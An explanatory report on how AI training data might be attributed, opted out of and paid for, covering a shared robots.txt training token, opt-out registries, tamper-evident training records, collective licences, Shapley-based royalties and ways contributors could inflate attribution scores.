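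Attribution could help calculate compensation. In the United States, a copyright owner can claim the infringer's profits from the infringement. The owner has to prove the relevant revenue, and the infringer can reduce the award by showing how much of the profit came from other sources. An AI company could therefore use attribution to argue that one writer's posts contributed almost nothing to its profits.

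In Kadrey v Meta, a case brought by authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models, Meta similarly argued that no single book had economic value as training data. It cited an expert's finding that one book changed a model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06%. The judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he thought that authors in other cases might defeat a fair use defence by showing that AI-generated books would flood the market. That harm depends on what a model can do after training on many authors' books, so an estimate of one book's influence would do little to prove or disprove it.

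## Opt-out signals, collective licences and payment by attribution

Most legal claims over training data arise after a company has used it. Consent schemes try to settle the matter earlier, by letting people refuse or by agreeing on a price. A refusal works without attribution as long as the company reads it and acts on it, but a royalty for each output depends entirely on attribution.

### One rule for several AI companies

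Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages they may visit. An owner who wanted to refuse AI training had to write a separate rule for each company's crawler. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, who works at Anthropic, proposed a single shared rule to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day.

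Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the existing format of robots.txt but puts the name of a purpose where an owner would normally name a crawler. The invented writer could add these lines:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /recipes/
```

The second line refuses training on the whole site, and the third makes an exception for pages under /recipes/. If two rules cover the same page, the one with the longer path applies. An "Allow" line expresses a preference in favour of training, so a company might later point to it as permission.

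Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a general rule for all crawlers doesn't count as this preference, so owners have to add the new lines even if their site already disallows every crawler. The new lines only state how a company may use a page after fetching it, and don't stop a crawler from fetching it.

Microsoft will follow the rule from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so in early 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has promised support "in the coming months". Kelley said Anthropic had begun work on it but gave no date.

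Google and Microsoft also differ on grounding, which means looking up web pages while answering a question. At Google, a site that refuses training through the new rule will normally also keep its pages from grounding answers in the Gemini app, because one existing setting controls both uses. Microsoft will offer a separate setting. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a publisher that refuses training but still lets Microsoft's Copilot assistant cite its articles.

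Microsoft's change could cancel some earlier opt-outs. Some sites now use the NoArchive and NoCache tags to keep pages out of its AI products, but the tags will stop doing this on 1 March 2027. Sasson says that once Microsoft finds either of its new settings anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page. An owner who updates only a few pages at first could therefore leave the others unprotected.

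### What the rule can't do

OpenAI calls its support a "voluntary effort" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. The IETF has not endorsed the proposal. Alissa Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone can submit such a draft and that people submit more than 1,000 a year. The IETF group working on AI preferences had already adopted two other drafts. Even so, she thinks support from the four largest companies could make Kelley's version the usual method, whatever the IETF decides.

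Meta has not committed to the opt-out token. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents publishers, objects that the AI companies have not promised to stop buying text from other firms that scrape the web or using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. If the writer's posts are in that archive, a new line on the writer's own site may not keep them out of training.

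Abu-Fadel also cites data from ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI crawlers. The four companies' crawlers made about 1 billion requests in 30 days, and 0.15% of these were for robots.txt files. That is 1.5 million checks, or an average of roughly 1,000 a day for each of the 50 or so publisher sites that ScalePost tracked. A crawler needs to read the file only occasionally, so the low percentage is little evidence of whether the companies obey it.

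The rule can affect only future training, and OpenAI made no commitment in its announcement about pages it has already collected. A company could apply a new opt-out to its stored copies before the next training run, but the writer would have to ask the company whether it does.

Whoever runs a site chooses whether to refuse AI training for everyone who posts there. A writer controls robots.txt on a personal website but not on a forum that reposts the work. The forum could refuse training on everything its members post, or sell their posts to an AI company, as Reddit has done. A large platform could give each member a choice by listing their pages separately in robots.txt, but members can't force it to.

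### Account settings and registries

Chatbot companies also collect what people type. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) covers the settings that let users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI refuse training on their conversations. These settings are easier for a company to apply than a robots.txt rule, because each conversation belongs to a known account, but the settings don't cover websites. If a friend pasted one of the writer's posts into a chatbot, whether the company could train on it would depend on the friend's setting.

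An opt-out registry lists works whose owners don't want them used for training, and developers check their data against it. Spawning, a company founded by artists, set up one of the best-known registries. By early 2023 it had recorded opt-outs for about 80 million images, and Stability AI had agreed to respect them when training its next image generator.

Like robots.txt, a registry of web addresses misses copies at other addresses. A registry of works could cover the forum's copies if developers compared the text. An exact comparison would miss a copy with a few words changed, and a looser one would sometimes flag quotations or unrelated text. The registry's operator would also have to check that the person opting out owns the work.

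| Method | Who controls it | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared robots.txt rule | The site's operator | Pages on that site | Copies on other sites |
| Blocking crawlers | The site's operator | Requests from crawlers the site can recognise | Pages collected earlier or by unknown crawlers |
| Account setting | The account holder | That person's conversations with one service | Websites and other people's conversations |
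| Registry of works | Whoever registers the work | Any copy a developer can match | Altered copies, and developers that don't check |

The IETF group's charter, which appears in *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, excludes registries, the technical enforcement of preferences and the auditing of AI training. The group can therefore define how an owner expresses a refusal, but somebody else would have to run a registry, and people will need another way to find out whether a company respected that refusal.

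### Records instead of statistical tests

A company could answer that question from its own records. For each document, it would save the web address, the date of collection, a fingerprint of the text, and the permission in force at the time, including a copy of the site's robots.txt file. It would also record which versions of the dataset included the document and which training runs used those versions. The writer could then learn, without a membership test, whether a model had trained on the posts.

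A record of past permissions would also help with disputes about timing. In the case over the LAION image dataset, the photographer lost partly because he couldn't show that software could have recognised the website's refusal in 2021. A saved copy of the refusal would have made this question easier to settle.

A company could alter its records after receiving a complaint. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a Merkle tree, a common way to make changes to a long list detectable. The company calculates a fingerprint (hash) for each document, joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one remains. If it publishes this final fingerprint before training, it can't later change any document on the list without changing the fingerprint.

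The tree also lets a company prove that one document is on the list without revealing the others. The company gives the writer one fingerprint for each level, and the writer combines these with the post's fingerprint to recalculate the final one. A tree of 4 billion documents has 32 levels, so the proof requires 32 fingerprints, or about 1 kilobyte.

Proving that a document is absent is harder. If the company sorts the fingerprints, it can show the two adjacent ones between which the post's fingerprint would fall. But changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, so this proves only that the exact version is missing, and the forum's altered copies could still be on the list.

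Xu and colleagues extend the idea to training. Their ledger records the documents in each batch, the model's test results and a fingerprint of its parameters. It links each entry to the one before it so that an auditor can detect later changes. The ledger doesn't prove that the company carried out the training it describes, so the kind of forgery that Thudi and colleagues demonstrated is still possible. It also identifies documents by ID number, so a company could change a document's text without changing its number, unless it derives the numbers from the text.

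Publishing the full records would expose personal data and much of what a company regards as a trade secret. A more realistic arrangement would let anyone query the records for a text or web address, and give an auditor or regulator full access. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) argues that creators' current protests are fundamentally about non-disclosure, which prevents them from exercising their rights. Records would address that complaint even if nobody could measure influence.

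### Licences that don't measure influence

The simplest payment is a flat fee for including a work in the training data. Suppose the invented company set aside $1 billion a year and divided it according to the number of tokens each person supplied. The writer, who supplied 40,000 of the 4 trillion tokens, would receive $10 a year, which might barely cover the cost of sending it.

A collective licence reduces these costs. An organisation negotiates one agreement for many owners, collects the money and divides it among them. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo was the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search. Music streaming services usually divide their revenue by how often people play each song. In AI search, the closest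 equivalent is the number of times a system retrieves a page, which the company's servers can count exactly.

No such count exists for training, because a model doesn't look up particular documents when it answers from its parameters. Wührl and colleagues suggest that blanket licences may satisfy some people who want payment without detailed attribution. Someone who wants recognition as an expert needs their name attached to particular ideas, which a blanket licence doesn't provide.

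### From a score to a payment

In September 2025, STIM, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, launched a collective licence for training AI on its members' music. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm company whose users generate songs. Licensees pay fees and a share of their revenue. They must also use attribution software, supplied at launch by Sureel, that is meant to trace generated music back to the songs that influenced it.

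If the licence in such an arrangement fixes the AI company's total payment, a wrong score only moves money from one songwriter to another. The songwriters therefore have more reason than the company to demand that the scores be tested against the results of retraining.

A 2024 proposal by Jiachen Wang and colleagues shows in detail how scores could become royalties. They measure how much each owner's data raises the logarithm of the probability of an output, calculate each owner's Shapley value, and divide it by the total for all owners. The result is the owner's share of the royalty. Suppose a model could learn to produce an answer from a newspaper archive and the writer's posts:

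| Sources in the training data | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 |
| The archive only | 0.10 |
| The posts only | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding the posts first doubles the probability, which raises its natural logarithm by 0.69. Adding them after the archive multiplies the probability by eight, which raises the logarithm by 2.08. The average is 1.39. The same calculation gives 3.00 for the archive, so the writer's share is 1.39/4.39, or about 32%, and the writer would receive $32 of a $100 royalty.

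Using the probability instead of its logarithm would raise the writer's share to 45%, even with the same models and data. The parties would therefore have to agree on a measure before anyone calculated a score.

Exact Shapley values for 20 owners would also take about a million models. Averaging over a random sample of orders needs fewer models. Xu and colleagues use 64 orders, which for 20 owners would still require up to 1,280 models.

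Their own pricing formula relies less on the score:

price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of the text with three estimates of its effect on a small model. The setting β controls how much the score affects the price. If the writer's base payment is $10 and β is 1, the price is between $10 and $20, so even a badly wrong score can't cost the writer more than $10. This limit is useful when scores are unreliable, but it also means payment depends mostly on volume.

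### Scores that ranked the sources backwards

In April 2026, Xu and colleagues tested their scores on three kinds of fine-tuning data: general instructions, school mathematics and computer code. They took 12 training examples of each kind and split each set into four sources. They used a logistic regression in place of the language model and retrained it without each source in turn to measure how useful that source had been. They then compared the resulting ranking of sources with the rankings from several scoring methods.

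Influence scores ranked the sources in almost the reverse order of their measured usefulness. The rank correlation was −0.98 for instructions, −0.94 for code and −0.88 for mathematics. A scheme that paid according to these scores would have given the most money to the least useful sources.

The researchers suggest that the tiny dataset and errors in the curvature estimate may be responsible. However, such errors would normally make a ranking look random, with a correlation near zero. Influence functions also work best on models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. The sign of the score may be a more likely explanation. The paper's formula estimates how extra weight on an example would change the model's loss, so a helpful example gets a negative score. If the researchers ranked the scores from highest to lowest without reversing the sign, accurate estimates would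 have produced this result.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence against influence functions, but it shows how easily a payment system could go wrong. A sign error would be hard to notice from the scores alone, but comparing even a few scores with the results of retraining would probably reveal it.

Shapley values and token counts also did poorly, with average correlations of −0.04 and −0.01 with measured usefulness. The leave-one-out score had a correlation of 0.99, but the researchers had defined usefulness in almost the same way, so this mainly shows that their calculation was consistent. With so few examples, we can't conclude much about a chatbot from these figures.

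### Raising a score without adding much

Contributors have a reason to manipulate attribution scores once those scores determine payments. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Hospitals, for example, could each train the model on their own records and send only the resulting model changes to a central server. The server combines the changes, returns the new model for another round, and scores each hospital's contribution.

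In the attack, one participant adds a small batch of artificial examples to its own data. It chooses categories that its real data lacks, then adjusts the examples before each round to meet three aims:

- The examples should push the model in the direction in which it is already improving.
- The push should be about as strong as an honest participant's, so that it doesn't look suspicious.
- The model should be able to learn the intended categories from the examples.

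The attacker can estimate the direction of improvement without seeing anyone else's data, by comparing the shared model from one round to the next. The scoring system gives credit for each small improvement, and the credit adds up over many rounds. Gao and colleagues report that the attack raised the attacker's score across several datasets, models and scoring methods, while most honest participants' shares fell. The model's accuracy held steady, and defences that look for unusual updates did not detect the attack.

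The scores are partly right here, because the artificial examples may help the model a little. But a hospital group paying for rare medical records doesn't want to pay for examples anyone could generate.

A contributor to an ordinary training corpus can't watch the model between rounds, but other attacks don't require this. In 2024, Xinhe Wang and colleagues found that an attacker could increase payments based on attribution by 185% to 643% by altering data to make it unusual for the model. The attack exploits the fact that unusual examples tend to have more influence.

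Copying text is even easier. When Xu and colleagues duplicated a source of meaningless text, ranking by volume promoted it, but their combined score did not move it to the top. However, their pricing formula multiplies the score by the number of tokens, so someone who posts the same text twice could still receive about twice the payment unless the scheme removes copies first.

### Checking a provider's scores

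The company has reasons to report low scores, and few contributors have the resources to repeat its calculations. In 2025, Ari Karchmer, Martin Pawelczyk and Seth Neel proposed an interactive proof for this situation. The company calculates the scores, then answers a series of challenges from a verifier with much less computing power. If the company follows the procedure, the verifier will very probably accept scores close to the best available. If it cheats, the verifier will very probably either notice or still end up with good scores.

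The verifier has to retrain some models itself, but the number depends on the accuracy it wants and doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. A small number can be enough. For instance, if a company falsified 5% of its retraining results, a simple spot check of 60 results, chosen at random and rerun, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false result.

Sixty training runs might be affordable for a small music generator or a fine-tuned model, but even one run for a chatbot pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would cost far more than an association of writers could afford. The method also checks scores that predict a model's behaviour by adding up the separate effects of its sources. When two sources are copies of each other, even the best such scores can be misleading, and the verifier would accept them.

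### Consent by one person, bargaining by many

Consent is individual because people have different reasons for refusing. Wührl and colleagues point out that some travel bloggers write for income, some to build a reputation, and others to support a cause. An association might get a good price for posts that one of its members doesn't want to sell at all. Publishers and platforms may also put their own interests first, and some have licensed creators' work without asking them.

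One reason to bargain collectively is that membership tests and influence estimates are both more reliable for large collections. A group also has more to withhold. A company can replace one food writer's posts with thousands of similar ones and its model will hardly change, but it may have no good substitute if most food writers refuse together.

Acting as a group also helps rights holders before anyone measures attribution. Guaglione (2026), in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*, reports that publishers jointly opposed new terms covering Meta's use of their content, and that Meta delayed the terms by a month. The delay is a modest result, but a single blogger would be unlikely to achieve it.

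Collective licensing can weaken consent if it includes people who never joined. In the Nordic countries, extended collective licences let an organisation license works by non-members in certain fields, though non-members can usually opt out. This makes it practical to license millions of works whose owners are hard to find, but it also means that a company may again use the writer's posts unless the writer finds out and objects.

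A better arrangement would let each person decide whether to take part and have the association set prices and inspect records. The association could charge a flat fee for training and ask for retrieval counts when a chatbot looks up its members' pages. It could reserve payment by influence for fine-tuned models small enough to retrain. Each member would probably still earn very little. The writer could also refuse to join, and the company would then need to keep the 40 posts and their copies out of its next training run, which it can do without estimating their worth.
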